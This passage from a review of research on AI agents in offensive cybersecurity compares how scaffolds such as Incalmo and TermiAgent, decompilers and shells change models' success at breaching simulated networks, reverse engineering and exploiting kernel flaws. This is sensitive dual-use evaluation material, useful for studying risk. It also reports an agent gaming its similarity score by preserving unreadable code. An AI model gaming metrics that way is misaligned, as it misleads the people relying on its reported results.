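The benchmark's design also favours the toolkit. The researchers built every attack path in the thirty generated networks from two kinds of step, moving to another machine and gaining higher privileges, and Incalmo has a ready-made task for each. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2025 account of the research that the team built some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind, and that the toolkit would need new ones to threaten real networks. The 85-point uplift was therefore measured with a toolkit that closely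 fits its targets, and it would probably be smaller on an unfamiliar network with different weaknesses.

### Removing parts of the toolkit

The ablations used ten of the 40 networks. Most of the ablations tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, ranging from small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o mini to Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Condition | Models tested | Networks with a success |
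|---|---|---|
| Full Incalmo | Ten | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| Five tasks, but the model can't query the information services | Ten | 1 to 5 fewer than with full Incalmo |
| Information services and 19 low-level actions, but not the five tasks | Ten | 0 of 10 for every model |
| Prompted shell | Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o | 2, 1 and 0 of 10 |
| A language model replaces all the task programs | Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 3 |

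The most striking result is that all ten models scored zero without the high-level tasks. They could still query the database and the attack graph, and they could choose from 19 predefined actions, such as reading a file or exploiting Apache Struts, which mirror the ones the task programs use internally. The models therefore still had the stored Struts exploit and much of the memory, but they had to work out how to combine them. This is direct evidence against the idea that Incalmo works simply because it supplies prewritten exploits.

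However, the zero probably overstates the value of the five tasks. Sonnet 4 obtained at least some data from two of these ten networks with only a prompted shell, so it did worse with the 19 actions than with an ordinary command line. The 19 fixed actions don't let a model improvise when a command fails, as a shell does. A fairer test would have removed the high-level tasks but offered the low-level actions and a shell together.

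Removing the models' access to the two information services had a smaller effect, reducing the number of networks on which they succeeded by one to five, depending on the model. But the task programs continued to use both services, so this experiment measures only the value of letting the planner query them. The paper's own example is hard to interpret because it changes both the model and its access to the services. GPT-4o mini succeeded on three networks without them, and the larger GPT-4o succeeded on eight with them.

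The researchers also replaced the task programs with a language model that had to work out the low-level commands. They used Sonnet 3.5 as both planner and executor on three networks and allowed it 10 interactions per task. It succeeded on none of the networks when it replaced the programs for all five tasks, but on all three when it replaced only the program for moving between machines.

In the second result, Sonnet 3.5 moved to other machines using its own commands, while conventional code did everything else and the command server maintained access to the captured machines. Incalmo normally consults its exploit library for this task, so one would expect stored knowledge to matter most there. Sonnet 3.5 may still have run publicly available exploit code, so this doesn't prove that it could write an exploit. But it suggests that the difficulty lay less in any single step than in getting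 five kinds of step right in sequence, which fits the way errors compound. The limit of 10 interactions may also have caused some of the failures, and three networks are too few for a firm conclusion.

None of the ablations removes only the exploits for the vulnerabilities in the test, so they don't show how much the exploit library contributes. The paper also describes Metasploit's library as an optional alternative to Incalmo's own and gives no separate results for it, so the scores are evidence about Metasploit-style automation and only indirect evidence about Metasploit itself.

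### Does the interface matter more than the model?

Singer and colleagues conclude that their abstractions matter more than model size in this field. They base this on a comparison of small models using the Incalmo toolkit with large models using a prompted shell. The small models collectively succeeded on nine of the ten networks, and the large models on two. In the Equifax simulation, Sonnet 4 extracted a single file using the shell, while the much cheaper Haiku 3.5 extracted all the data from every database using Incalmo.

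The claim is right for the range of models tested. When every model had Incalmo, scores differed between models by at most three networks out of ten, while changing the tool condition raised Sonnet 4's score from two networks to at least six.

It is much less secure outside that range. The researchers also tried open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Llama 3, but only the commercial models produced meaningful results. They report that DeepSeek and Llama 3 didn't follow instructions and couldn't execute shell commands correctly. So Incalmo requires a model above some minimum level of ability, and the ten models in the comparison would naturally look alike because they had all passed it.

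A floor effect may also hide differences between the models, since all three scored between zero and two out of ten with a prompted shell. In Anthropic's 2025 account, the stronger model, Sonnet 3.5, outperformed Haiku 3.5 in the harder condition, where neither had the toolkit, though both were far from completing an attack.

The claim also may not generalize to other interfaces and models, because how much the model matters depends on which models one compares. A comparison among models released within a couple of years of each other can't show how a later model will perform in a plain shell. Anthropic published some evidence on this in January 2026.

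### Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the toolkit

Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an ordinary shell on a Kali Linux machine and tested it on the Equifax simulation. The model recognised the Struts flaw immediately and wrote code to exploit it without looking anything up. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that the model could now succeed on a minority of the networks without the custom toolkit earlier models had needed.

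A companion page from Anthropic compares this with two runs by the older Sonnet 3.5, one from a shell and one with Incalmo. From a shell, Sonnet 3.5 spent its time exploring the machine it was attacking from and never scanned the target network. It decided its environment was too restricted and gave up. With Incalmo, it found the credentials for all 48 databases and copied out their contents. Sonnet 4.5, from a shell, scanned the target, identified the flaw, broke into the web server and used it to reach the databases.

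The comparison shows clearly what the toolkit had been replacing. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 3.5 already had the strategic reasoning for the attack but lacked the technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems on its own. The claim about knowledge is convincing, but the claim about strategy gives the older model too much credit, because a menu of five tasks that begins with a scan already supplies some of the strategy. Without the menu, Sonnet 3.5 didn't start looking for its target.

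Anthropic describes Sonnet 4.5's exploit as a reproduction of an existing one for a well-documented flaw from 2017. The model had the knowledge needed to write the exploit, whereas Incalmo supplied it from the toolkit's library. This is a change in capability because an attacker no longer needs the library for that flaw, but it is little evidence of what the model can do with flaws that have no published exploit. Singer and colleagues also released their networks, prompts and logs, and warned that developers might include MHBench in training data. That possibility makes the simulation a weaker test for each new model.

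Sonnet 4.5 succeeded from the shell in 2 of 5 attempts, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 85% for its true success rate. The result shows that the model can complete this attack from a shell, but five attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely.

It is also unclear how complete the attack was. The announcement Schneier quotes claims that Sonnet 4.5 could extract all of the simulated personal information, but the run on the companion page lists "2+" database files for Sonnet 4.5, against 48 for the older model with Incalmo. The page may show only part of the run, or a different one. Still, a lenient definition of success that counts data from a single database would hide such a difference. The older Sonnet 4 had already met that definition on the Equifax network from a prompted shell.

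On this one network, where both the attack and the flaw it exploits are famous, the Incalmo toolkit looks like a substitute for model skill. It took Sonnet 3.5 from giving up to complete success, but could add at most 60 percentage points to the 40% that Sonnet 4.5 achieved from a shell. Sonnet 4.5 still made no meaningful progress without the toolkit on five of the nine networks Anthropic tested.

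The companion page gives no result for Sonnet 4.5 with Incalmo, so an interaction effect can't be calculated from it. AISI has tested newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview, on multi-step ranges, but these are different networks, so the results can't show how much Incalmo would add to those models.

### TermiAgent and its packaged exploits

TermiAgent, a system from Fudan University, comes closer to isolating the value of stored exploits. In *Shell or Nothing*, Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe building it because they considered Metasploit's catalogue too small and too old. They found that, among flaws disclosed between 2015 and 2025 that let an attacker run code on another machine, Metasploit covered only about half as many as the exploits published on GitHub did.

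Exploits from GitHub are rarely ready to use because they are written in different programming languages, need particular software versions and often have poor documentation. Mai and colleagues had a language model read each project and fill in a structured description with over ten fields, such as the language, the required libraries and the steps for running the code. Their system used this description to generate a short manual and, where necessary, a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. This produced 1,378 packaged exploits, and the researchers added 1,077 modules from Metasploit.

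Packaged exploits don't always work. For each of 30 known flaws, the researchers picked one packaged project and tried it against a vulnerable target, and 63% succeeded. When they left the required code libraries out of the description, none succeeded. Running even a finished exploit takes a good deal of unstated practical knowledge, which is one reason a curated library such as Metasploit's is useful to people as well as to models.

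The test targets come from the team's own benchmark, TermiBench. Each machine runs one vulnerable service and up to seven harmless ones. The agent knows only the range of network addresses, and it succeeds if it gets a working command line on the target. The ablation used the open-weight model Qwen3-30B on 230 machines, with five attempts per machine, and counted a machine as a success if at least one attempt worked. The full TermiAgent succeeded on 118 machines, compared with 83 when it ran without the packaged GitHub exploits.

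The stored exploits therefore added about 15 percentage points. The Metasploit modules apparently stayed in place, so this compares a larger library with a smaller one, and an agent with no library might have done much worse. The 230 machines aren't really independent, because the whole benchmark contains only 30 different flaws and many machines share one. The margin of error is about ±9 points if each machine counts separately, but closer to ±25 if each flaw counts only once.

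TermiAgent's memory mattered more. It normally stores what it has learned in a tree, with branches for each machine, service and possible attack, and shows the model only the branch it is working on. When the researchers showed the model the entire tree instead, it lost 79 of the 118 machines. The largest losses were on machines with eight services, where there is the most irrelevant information. Incalmo's database of discoveries addresses the same problem, and both ablations suggest that a good part of what looks like attacking skill depends on finding the right fact at the right moment.

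At-least-once scoring is a bigger concern here than on MHBench. Success on 118 of 230 machines could mean that about half of all attempts succeeded, or only about one in ten if each of those machines was compromised just once. Mai and colleagues don't distinguish between these cases.

TermiAgent's results across models are more surprising than Incalmo's. With TermiAgent, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 succeeded on 137 machines, compared with 118 for the 30-billion version, 91 for GPT-5 and 67 for the 1.7-billion version. Refusals can't explain GPT-5's low score, because it refused in only 11 of 1,150 attempts. Since a model small enough to run on a laptop beat GPT-5, the scaffold either handled most of the task itself or hindered GPT-5.

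The same researchers' results on Auto-Pen-Bench, a set of 33 puzzles in the style of CTFs, point to the scaffold getting in the way. They ran four models both with TermiAgent and with the simple agent that comes with the benchmark:

| Model | Simple agent | TermiAgent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 | 11 | −11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 | 15 | +12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 10 | +5 |

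TermiAgent helped the three open-weight models but halved GPT-5's score. Its effect on GPT-5 was 23 tasks lower than its effect on Qwen3-30B, an interaction of −70 percentage points with a margin of about ±30. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it reflects the whole scaffold, because the prompts and memory changed along with the tools. Mai and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 had seen the benchmark's official solutions in training. Those solutions use the simple agent, so memorisation would inflate GPT-5's score of 22 with that agent and make TermiAgent look more harmful than it is.

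Another possible explanation is that TermiAgent had a problem similar to one seen in VulnBot, a competing system. When the researchers tried GPT-5 in VulnBot, it wrote longer and more complex commands than DeepSeek-V3, and VulnBot's execution software couldn't handle them. Scaffold builders often design around the mistakes of weaker models, and the resulting restrictions can hurt a strong model more than the scaffold helps it.

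### Known flaws and absent defenders

Incalmo and TermiAgent both attack through flaws that were public before the test. If Incalmo has no exploit for a server's flaw, its program for moving between machines has nothing to run. A model restricted to the five tasks can't write the missing exploit, so it could do worse with the toolkit than with a shell. Singer and colleagues suggest using a model-driven task agent in place of that program, which would make the result depend on the model's own skill again. This limit matters less for many real intrusions, because attackers often use known flaws that the owner hasn't patched, as they did at Equifax.

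The simulated networks in the Incalmo studies also had no active defences, so nobody watched the traffic, blocked an address or disconnected a machine. In one trial, Haiku 3.5 infected all 15 external web servers twice and lost 35 minutes, with no other consequence. On a defended network, the second round would have given defenders another 15 chances to notice the attack. Incalmo takes its malware from Caldera, which is open source, so security vendors could probably update their software to detect it.

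Defences would also hinder the prompted shell, since at least 47% of its commands in the detailed analysis served no purpose and each would risk detection. It is unclear whether defences would shrink or widen the toolkit's advantage. An experiment could test this by giving each condition one attempt on a monitored network and ending the run at the first alarm. Incalmo's task programs would then have to work reliably without triggering alarms, though they were not designed to avoid detection.

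## Experiments with Ghidra and other decompilers

A decompiler makes a program easier to read but, unlike an exploit library, does not give a model finished attacks. How much it helps depends on the model and on whether the model has to fetch the code itself.

Most research agents for reverse engineering read code from Ghidra or IDA Pro, a commercial tool with its own decompiler, according to the review *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026).

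### What decompiled code keeps and loses

A decompiler can usually recover a program's arithmetic, loops, constants and calls, but not its comments or the function and variable names that developers often strip out before release. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (Archibald and Thijssen, 2026) gives the example of a function that finds the largest number in a list. The programmer called the list "arr" and the running maximum "max", but they appear as "param_1" and "iVar2" in the decompiled version. The logic is the same, but a reader has to follow the whole loop to learn that "iVar2" is the maximum.

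Decompiled code is closer to a model's training data than disassembly, which lists the processor's instructions one by one. Doria and colleagues found that decompiled code also took up about half as many tokens as disassembly across 4,000 real programs.

The quality of the decompiled code also affects how well a model performs. *ASAP* (2026) describes a system that refines decompiler output and raises the share of functions that compile again from 85.5% to 96.6%. When the researchers gave one language model the same prompts with different versions of the decompiled code, it did better overall with the refined version at recovering function signatures, summarising code and classifying algorithms.

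Decompilers also differ in the style of their output. *REBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on recovering names and types, suggests that models trained on Ghidra's output perform poorly on the output of other decompilers. A description of an experiment's tool condition is therefore incomplete if it doesn't specify which decompiler was used.

### Nine models and two programs

Doria and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on how models use this kind of code. They gave nine models two small programs to reverse engineer. One, RPC, is a network service that encodes and encrypts its messages. The other, Secrets, is a file manager that keeps its files encrypted. The models had to find and explain the weaknesses in each program.

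The models used IDA Pro through an MCP server with 61 tools, which let them decompile a function, see which functions call it, or inspect stored data. They couldn't run the programs. Every model had the same tools and a simple prompt with no advice on strategy.

Each model had five attempts at each program and wrote an explanation of the program after each attempt. GPT-5.1 checked each explanation against seven yes-or-no questions, which gave an understanding score from 0 to 7. In a sample of 200 checks, GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators 94.5% of the time. The human scores come from an earlier study of 48 people and cover only the ten who gained points fastest on each program.

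| | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (open-weight) | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B (open-weight) | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 0.0 | 2.0 |

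The researchers could rule out the top three models scoring more than one point below the ten best people. These models took about 11 minutes per program, while the people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets. However, both programs and their source code were public before some of the models finished training, so part of the models' understanding may come from memory.

Seventeen runs scored zero. In twelve of them, the model made at most two useful tool calls, so it had read little code when it wrote a full explanation that was mostly invented. Only open-weight models failed this way. A full context window didn't cause these failures, since no model used more than about 14% of its window on average.

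### Better code or easier access

Two further experiments separate the effect of code quality from the effect of having to fetch the code. In one, the researchers changed the decompile tool to return the function's original source code and kept the models, prompt and other tools the same. The average score across all nine models rose by 0.80 points on RPC and 0.58 on Secrets. No decompiler can be expected to improve on the original source, so these gains are a rough upper limit on what a perfect decompiler would have added for agents working this way.

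In the other experiment, the models had no tools. The researchers put the whole program in the prompt, either as disassembly or as decompiler output from IDA Pro, Ghidra, angr or r2dec. The table gives the change in average score from the ordinary runs with tools. The "frontier" group is GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the model received | Open-weight, RPC | Open-weight, Secrets | Frontier, RPC | Frontier, Secrets |
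|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code through the tools | +0.67 | +0.77 | +1.07 | +0.20 |
| Whole program, IDA decompiler | +2.73 | +1.37 | +0.80 | −0.20 |
| Whole program, Ghidra | +2.60 | +0.57 | +0.60 | −0.53 |
| Whole program, angr | +2.17 | +0.50 | +1.47 | +0.20 |
| Whole program, r2dec | +0.80 | −0.03 | +0.67 | −0.53 |
| Whole program, IDA disassembly | +0.43 | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.87 |

Although decompiled code is worse than source code, it gave the open-weight models four times the gain on RPC when they didn't have to fetch it. The clearest case is Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Its score on RPC rose from 3.2 to 6.8 with IDA's decompiled code and to a perfect 7.0 with Ghidra's. Gemma could evidently interpret the program's code, but with the tools it had failed to collect the right functions or to combine what it found in them.

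A model can therefore score low with tools even if it can understand the code. Source code helped the weaker models little in the first experiment because a model that makes only two tool calls sees hardly any of it. When the whole program is in the prompt, the model no longer has to choose tools or search, and it sees all the functions together. The experiment can't show which of these changes mattered most.

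The form of the code also mattered. In two of the table's conditions, the model receives the whole program from IDA, either decompiled or as disassembly, and doesn't have to search for it. Open-weight models scored 2.30 points higher on RPC and 1.70 higher on Secrets with the decompiled code. This comparison is the closest the study comes to measuring what a decompiler adds for a model that already has the disassembly, although the paper doesn't test the difference for significance. For the frontier group, the differences were only 0.13 and 0.67 points.

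Large programs limit this approach. The complete decompiled code was too long for context windows of at least a million tokens for 1.9% of the Linux system programs in the sample of 4,000 and 39.1% of the Windows applications. For the single-processor models, it was too long for 66.6% of the Windows applications. Gemma's perfect score is therefore evidence about small programs. On larger ones, Gemma would often have to go back to fetching code piece by piece.

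### Do strong models need better tools?

Doria and colleagues detected no significant change for the frontier group. Their results support only a much narrower claim than "strong models don't need better tools."

Source code raised the frontier group's RPC score by 1.07 points, more than the open-weight group's 0.67. The frontier result wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests (q = 0.148, where q is the corrected p-value). However, the group had only three models, and their scores varied widely, so the result is still weak evidence for an effect and doesn't suggest that the effect is zero.

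The strongest models also had almost no room to improve on RPC. GPT-5.5 Pro's average of 6.8 means it scored 7 in four runs and 6 in the fifth. If it had scored 7 every time with better code, the two sets of runs would have differed only by that single 6, which would fall among the ordinary runs half the time by chance. No improvement for this model could therefore have been statistically significant.

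The frontier models' average gain came mostly from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was much older than the other two. An average gain of 1.07 points across three models is 3.2 points in total. GPT-5.5 Pro and Opus 4.8 could have contributed at most 0.6 of that between them, so Gemini must have risen from 2.2 to at least 4.8. By the same calculation, it scored at least 6.0 with the whole program decompiled by angr. Its gains were much more like Gemma's than like those of the other frontier models.

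The result is clearer when the models are grouped by their scores with the ordinary tools. With source code, the three strongest models, including the open-weight Kimi K3, gained an average of 0.27 points on RPC and 0.07 on Secrets, while the other six gained 1.07 and 0.83. This grouping slightly exaggerates the contrast, since models that scored low by chance the first time tend to improve anyway. The Secrets result is more informative because the three strongest models averaged about 6.1 there and had nearly a full point left to gain. Their small gain probably means that better code added little to their understanding of that program.

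With ordinary decompiled code, the three strongest models used a method the researchers call greedy fetching. They jumped between unrelated parts of the program, retrieved most of its functions and rarely returned to one. On RPC, typically only 8% of their function views were repeats, compared with 86% for the best people. When the tool returned source code instead, these models read less and understood about as much. They looked at 65% of the functions in RPC, down from 89%, and 33% in Secrets, down from 73%. Reading less could well raise their scores on a program too large to fit in the context window.

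A text version of the paper's results almost certainly contains a misprint or a conversion error. It gives q = 0.0013 for the frontier group's gain of 0.67 on RPC with disassembly, which would make that gain highly significant. Doria and colleagues write, however, that no result for the frontier group remained significant after correction, and the same gain with r2dec has q = 0.425. The baseline scores also rule out such a low q-value, because most of the gain must again come from Gemini, whose scores varied widely between runs. Recalculating with scores that fit the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.1 even in the most favourable case, and the correction can only raise it.

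Removing the tools sometimes hurt strong models. On Secrets, GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K3 both did significantly worse when given r2dec's decompilation of the whole program instead of their usual tools, and Kimi K3 also did worse when given disassembly. In all three comparisons, every run without tools scored below every run with them.

These results are only just significant. With five runs in each condition, the smallest possible p-value is 2 in 252, or about 0.008. Across 90 such comparisons, at least 15 had to reach that minimum for any to pass the corrected 5% threshold, and exactly 15 did. The losses are also hard to interpret because the models lost their tools and received a poorer form of the code at the same time. When they received IDA's decompiled code, the frontier group's average on Secrets fell by only 0.20 points, which could easily be chance. The harm may therefore have come mainly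 from the worse code.

Tests on commercial software provide better evidence that strong models need more than basic decompiler access. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) compares SLYP, an agent with specialised analysis tools, with Codex running GPT-5.4 and Claude Code running Opus 4.6, two general-purpose agents that could decompile, disassemble and look up functions. Each of the three found between 49 and 64 vulnerable functions, but Codex produced 2.5 times as many false positives as SLYP, and Claude Code 4.3 times as many. SLYP also follows a more systematic checking procedure, so the tools may not account for the whole difference.

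In a second stage, the agents had to confirm the flaws by building and running a test program. Codex and Claude Code scored 0 out of 40 because they could not compile or run anything. Any model with that limitation would have scored zero, however well it read code, so these scores do not measure reasoning ability.

### When the tools work and the agent still fails

The weaker models in the IDA experiments often failed at using the tools. Models from the Claude and GPT-5 families more often fail later, after obtaining the code. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) ran nine such models on 88 reverse-engineering CTFs to examine where they fail. It divided each attempt into stages, from identifying the file to submitting the flag. All the models had the same disassemblers, decompilers, debuggers and scripting tools, so the study doesn't measure how much the tools help.

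The researchers used fixed rules to detect visible actions, such as running a debugger or writing a script. They used a language model to judge the stages that require understanding from the transcript, without telling it whether the attempt had succeeded, and required it to cite evidence for each stage it credited. In a sample of 15 attempts, the model agreed with a human expert on 88% of these verdicts, and most of its errors were stages it should have credited but didn't.

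On the harder of the two sets of tasks, successful and failed attempts diverged when the agent had to understand the algorithm:

| Share of attempts in which the agent | Solved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed the program's structure by decompiling or disassembling it | 64% | 82% |
| Understood the relevant control flow | 54% | 54% |
| Recognised the main algorithm | 76% | 46% |
| Stated the conditions that a correct input must meet | 49% | 19% |
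| Built a program to find the answer | 81% | 54% |

Failed attempts were more likely than successful ones to reach the decompiling or disassembling stage. Many also included a program to find the answer, although only 19% had established the conditions a correct answer must meet. Tool errors ended only 4% of failed attempts across all the tasks. The usual obstacle for these models was therefore understanding the code that the tools returned. The table doesn't show that this understanding was necessary, because about half of the successful agents never stated the conditions either.

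The easier tasks, from the picoCTF competition, are much less informative. The agent decompiled or disassembled the program in only 6% of successful attempts, so it often found the flag by a shortcut. Opus 4.7 could also produce 2 of the 27 flags from the task descriptions alone, presumably from memory.

A model can use the tools well and still do badly. The code-specialised GPT-5.3 Codex used the dedicated analysis tools more than any other model and completed the largest share of the stages on average, but it solved the fewest tasks, 45%. It gave up in 98% of its failures.

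Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked competence rather than resources. Half of the failures occurred because the agent ran out of budget, so they tested the effect of relaxing the limits. Raising the budget from $3 to $5 per task turned 14% of Opus 4.7's failures into successes, and instructing Codex to persist did the same for 10% to 15% of its failures. The extra resources probably helped even less than these figures suggest, because each model initially had only one attempt per task and some failures might have succeeded on a second attempt with no changes, which the study doesn't check. However, a $2 increase is a weak test of what a much larger budget could do, especially as AISI found substantial gains on other cyber tasks with 50 million tokens.

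Another benchmark scores tool use separately from finding flaws, and its results show that being able to operate a decompiler is not enough to find a few suspicious lines in a large program. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) hid backdoors, which are secret ways past a program's security, in large compiled programs and gave agents tools such as Ghidra to find them. Claude Opus 4.5 passed every run of six tasks that only required it to decompile a program with Ghidra or radare2, according to *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.5*, a results page from Quesma, the company behind the benchmark. But it succeeded on only 37% of the backdoor tasks, and the newer Opus 4.6 on 49%, according to Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*.

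With newer models, the main obstacle seems to have shifted from understanding a flaw to exploiting it. *CyberBinGym* (2026) gave agents running GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 compiled security patches. The agents had to work out which flaw each patch fixed and then use it to attack a vulnerable service. Their success rates were 64 to 79 percentage points higher at identifying the flaw than at exploiting it. These results aren't directly comparable with *Reveree*'s, because the tasks differ from CTFs and the patch shows the agent where to look.

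Recent agents haven't mastered compiled programs in general, though. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) introduces a benchmark designed to exclude programs that models could have seen in training. It reports that agents still struggle on this benchmark, despite strong security skills with source code.

### Rewriting Ghidra's output

Archibald and Thijssen, of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, instead had agents rewrite decompiled code so that a person can read it. Their first agent controlled Ghidra through an MCP server and could rename functions and correct types. When a program had hundreds of functions, the agent properly analysed only 10% to 15% of them. Its early analysis was careful, but it soon started writing placeholders and later misremembered functions it had already examined.

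The strong agents in the IDA experiments viewed around 90% of the functions in RPC, but that program was small and the task was different. Archibald and Thijssen also steered their agent towards disassembly because they feared that errors in Ghidra's decompiled code would mislead it. The poor coverage is therefore evidence about long tasks without clear goals and doesn't show that decompiled code was unhelpful.

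The researchers blamed the lack of a measurable goal, so they gave the next agent a score to maximise. They recompiled its code and measured how closely the structure of the result matched the original program. The scores rose from 0.5–0.7 to 0.85–0.95, but the code became harder to read. The score didn't measure readability, and the agent gamed it by keeping the decompiler's meaningless names, vague types and odd control flow, which was the easiest way to preserve the structure.

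Their third version combines similarity with three measures of readability:

$$\mathrm{QRS} = g \times (0.34L + 0.33S + 0.33Q)$$

$L$ rises when the code is more predictable to a small language model, $S$ rises when functions are short and simply structured, and $Q$ rises when the code has fewer typical decompiler faults, such as meaningless names. The factor $g$ is 1 if the recompiled program is at least 85% similar to the original, and 0.1 otherwise. This requirement is meant to stop the agent from making the code more readable by changing what it does.

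The factor $g$ also makes improvements in the score hard to interpret. If the readability part is 0.7, the total is 0.07 while the code doesn't compile and 0.70 once it compiles and passes the similarity test, even if the code is no easier to read. None of Ghidra's initial output in the experiment compiled, so much of the reported average rise of 0.42 may come from fixing compiler errors.

The next test compared the agent with and without a shell, which let it run a compiler and read the errors. Of 210 simple programs, 53 failed to reach the target score without the shell and 18 failed with it. The success rate rose about 17 percentage points, from 75% to 91%. The margin of error is about ±7 points if the programs are independent, but it should be much wider because the paper mentions only 12 unique programs. The shell also cut the rounds of revision from 1,453 to 826, although each round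 took longer.

The shell clearly helped the agent reach its target, but it is unclear whether it made the code more readable. Archibald and Thijssen used the same score to guide the agent and to judge the result, and they acknowledge that they haven't yet checked the score against the opinions of human readers.

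## Experiments with debuggers, packet readers and plain shells

Unlike a decompiler, a debugger lets a person or an agent watch a program run. It can pause the program at a chosen point, called a breakpoint, and show what is in memory. Like Metasploit's console, a debugger is interactive and needs a session that stays open. In 2024, two teams beat the earlier scores on the same CTF benchmark, one with an agent built around interactive tools and the other with those tools banned.

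### Two agents on InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in the original study, and Google DeepMind later reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 it tried. In September 2024, Abramovich and colleagues introduced EnIGMA, an agent with interactive tools that included a debugger and a way to keep a connection to a remote server open. EnIGMA solved 72 of the 100 tasks.

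Three months later, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported that an agent without any interactive tools solved 81 of 85 tasks, or 95%. The researchers worked at Palisade Research, which attributes the earlier low scores to poor elicitation. Their agent typed ordinary commands on a Kali Linux machine. It wrote a short thought before each action and made a plan partway through, and it had up to 30 turns per attempt and five attempts per task.

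The difference between 72% and 95% exaggerates the improvement. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks, mostly because they needed internet resources that were no longer available. EnIGMA solved 85% of the remaining tasks if it failed all 15, and 67% if it solved all 15. Repeated attempts also raise scores. In the benchmark's original set-up, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one attempt and 43 with ten.

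The Palisade researchers also changed their agent one part at a time:

| Change to the full agent | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o makes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No added security tools or Python packages | 78 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| Commands stop after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns per attempt instead of 30 | 77 |
| The benchmark's original command format | 73 |
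| GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o for thoughts and actions | 71 |

Without the added tools, the agent solved three fewer tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. How the agent accessed the tools seems to have mattered more. The full agent used a feature that forces the model's output into a fixed structure, so the scaffold can always find the command. Without this feature, the agent solved eight fewer tasks, although it could still run the same programs. These differences would probably be larger with one attempt instead of five, because extra attempts let the agent recover from mistakes.

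EnIGMA's result and Palisade's are compatible, since interactive tools can help one agent even if another scores high without them. Palisade's agent could write Python, and a script that carries out the whole exchange can often replace an interactive session. The two studies also used different prompts and budgets, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much a debugger would have helped Palisade's agent.

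InterCode-CTF could hardly have measured that contribution. Only four tasks remained unsolved, so no further tool could have added more than about 5 percentage points. The benchmark also has few tasks where a debugger and a live connection matter most. Palisade Research reports a perfect score in binary exploitation (attacking flaws in compiled programs), but only one task remained in that category after the exclusions.

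Memorisation is another problem. Turtayev and colleagues noticed an older model guessing flags that belonged to other tasks. When they told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine tasks right. They judged seven of these straightforward, and they suspect that parts of the benchmark were in the training data. Memorised flags can't easily explain the whole improvement, though, since GPT-4o solved 26 tasks in the original set-up and the full agent with GPT-4o as its planner solved 79. They declared the benchmark saturated and recommended harder ones.

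### Linux kernel flaws with fewer tools

The effect of tools is easier to see on a harder test. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 security patches for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each patch, the agent had to identify the flaw it fixed and write a small program, called a proof of concept, that crashed an unpatched kernel. All 100 flaws were known to be exploitable because they came from a Google programme that pays researchers for demonstrating working attacks on the kernel.

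The agent had four groups of MCP tools for browsing the kernel's source code, starting and restarting a virtual machine running the unpatched kernel, typing commands on that machine, and inspecting the running kernel with the debugger GDB. The researchers used two models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max at a very high reasoning setting and GPT-5.1 Codex at a medium one. They ran each condition once per flaw, except for the full condition with Codex Max, which they repeated.

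| Condition | Codex Max, flaws reproduced (of 100) | Codex, flaws reproduced (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 56 | 47 |
| All tools, second run | 52 | – |
| No specialised utilities | 46 | 50 |
| No debugger | 55 | 47 |
| Simpler instructions | 50 | 46 |
| No written description of the patch | 39 | 36 |

The specialised utilities are command-line programs that configure particular parts of the kernel, such as its packet filter. Removing them lowered Codex Max's score by 10 points and raised Codex's by 3, but neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.20 and 0.78).

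The second run shows how much scores vary when nothing changes. Codex Max reproduced 11 flaws only in the first run and 7 only in the second, so 18 of the 100 outcomes changed. At that rate, the scores of two identical runs will usually fall within about 8 points of each other:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{18} \approx 8.3$$

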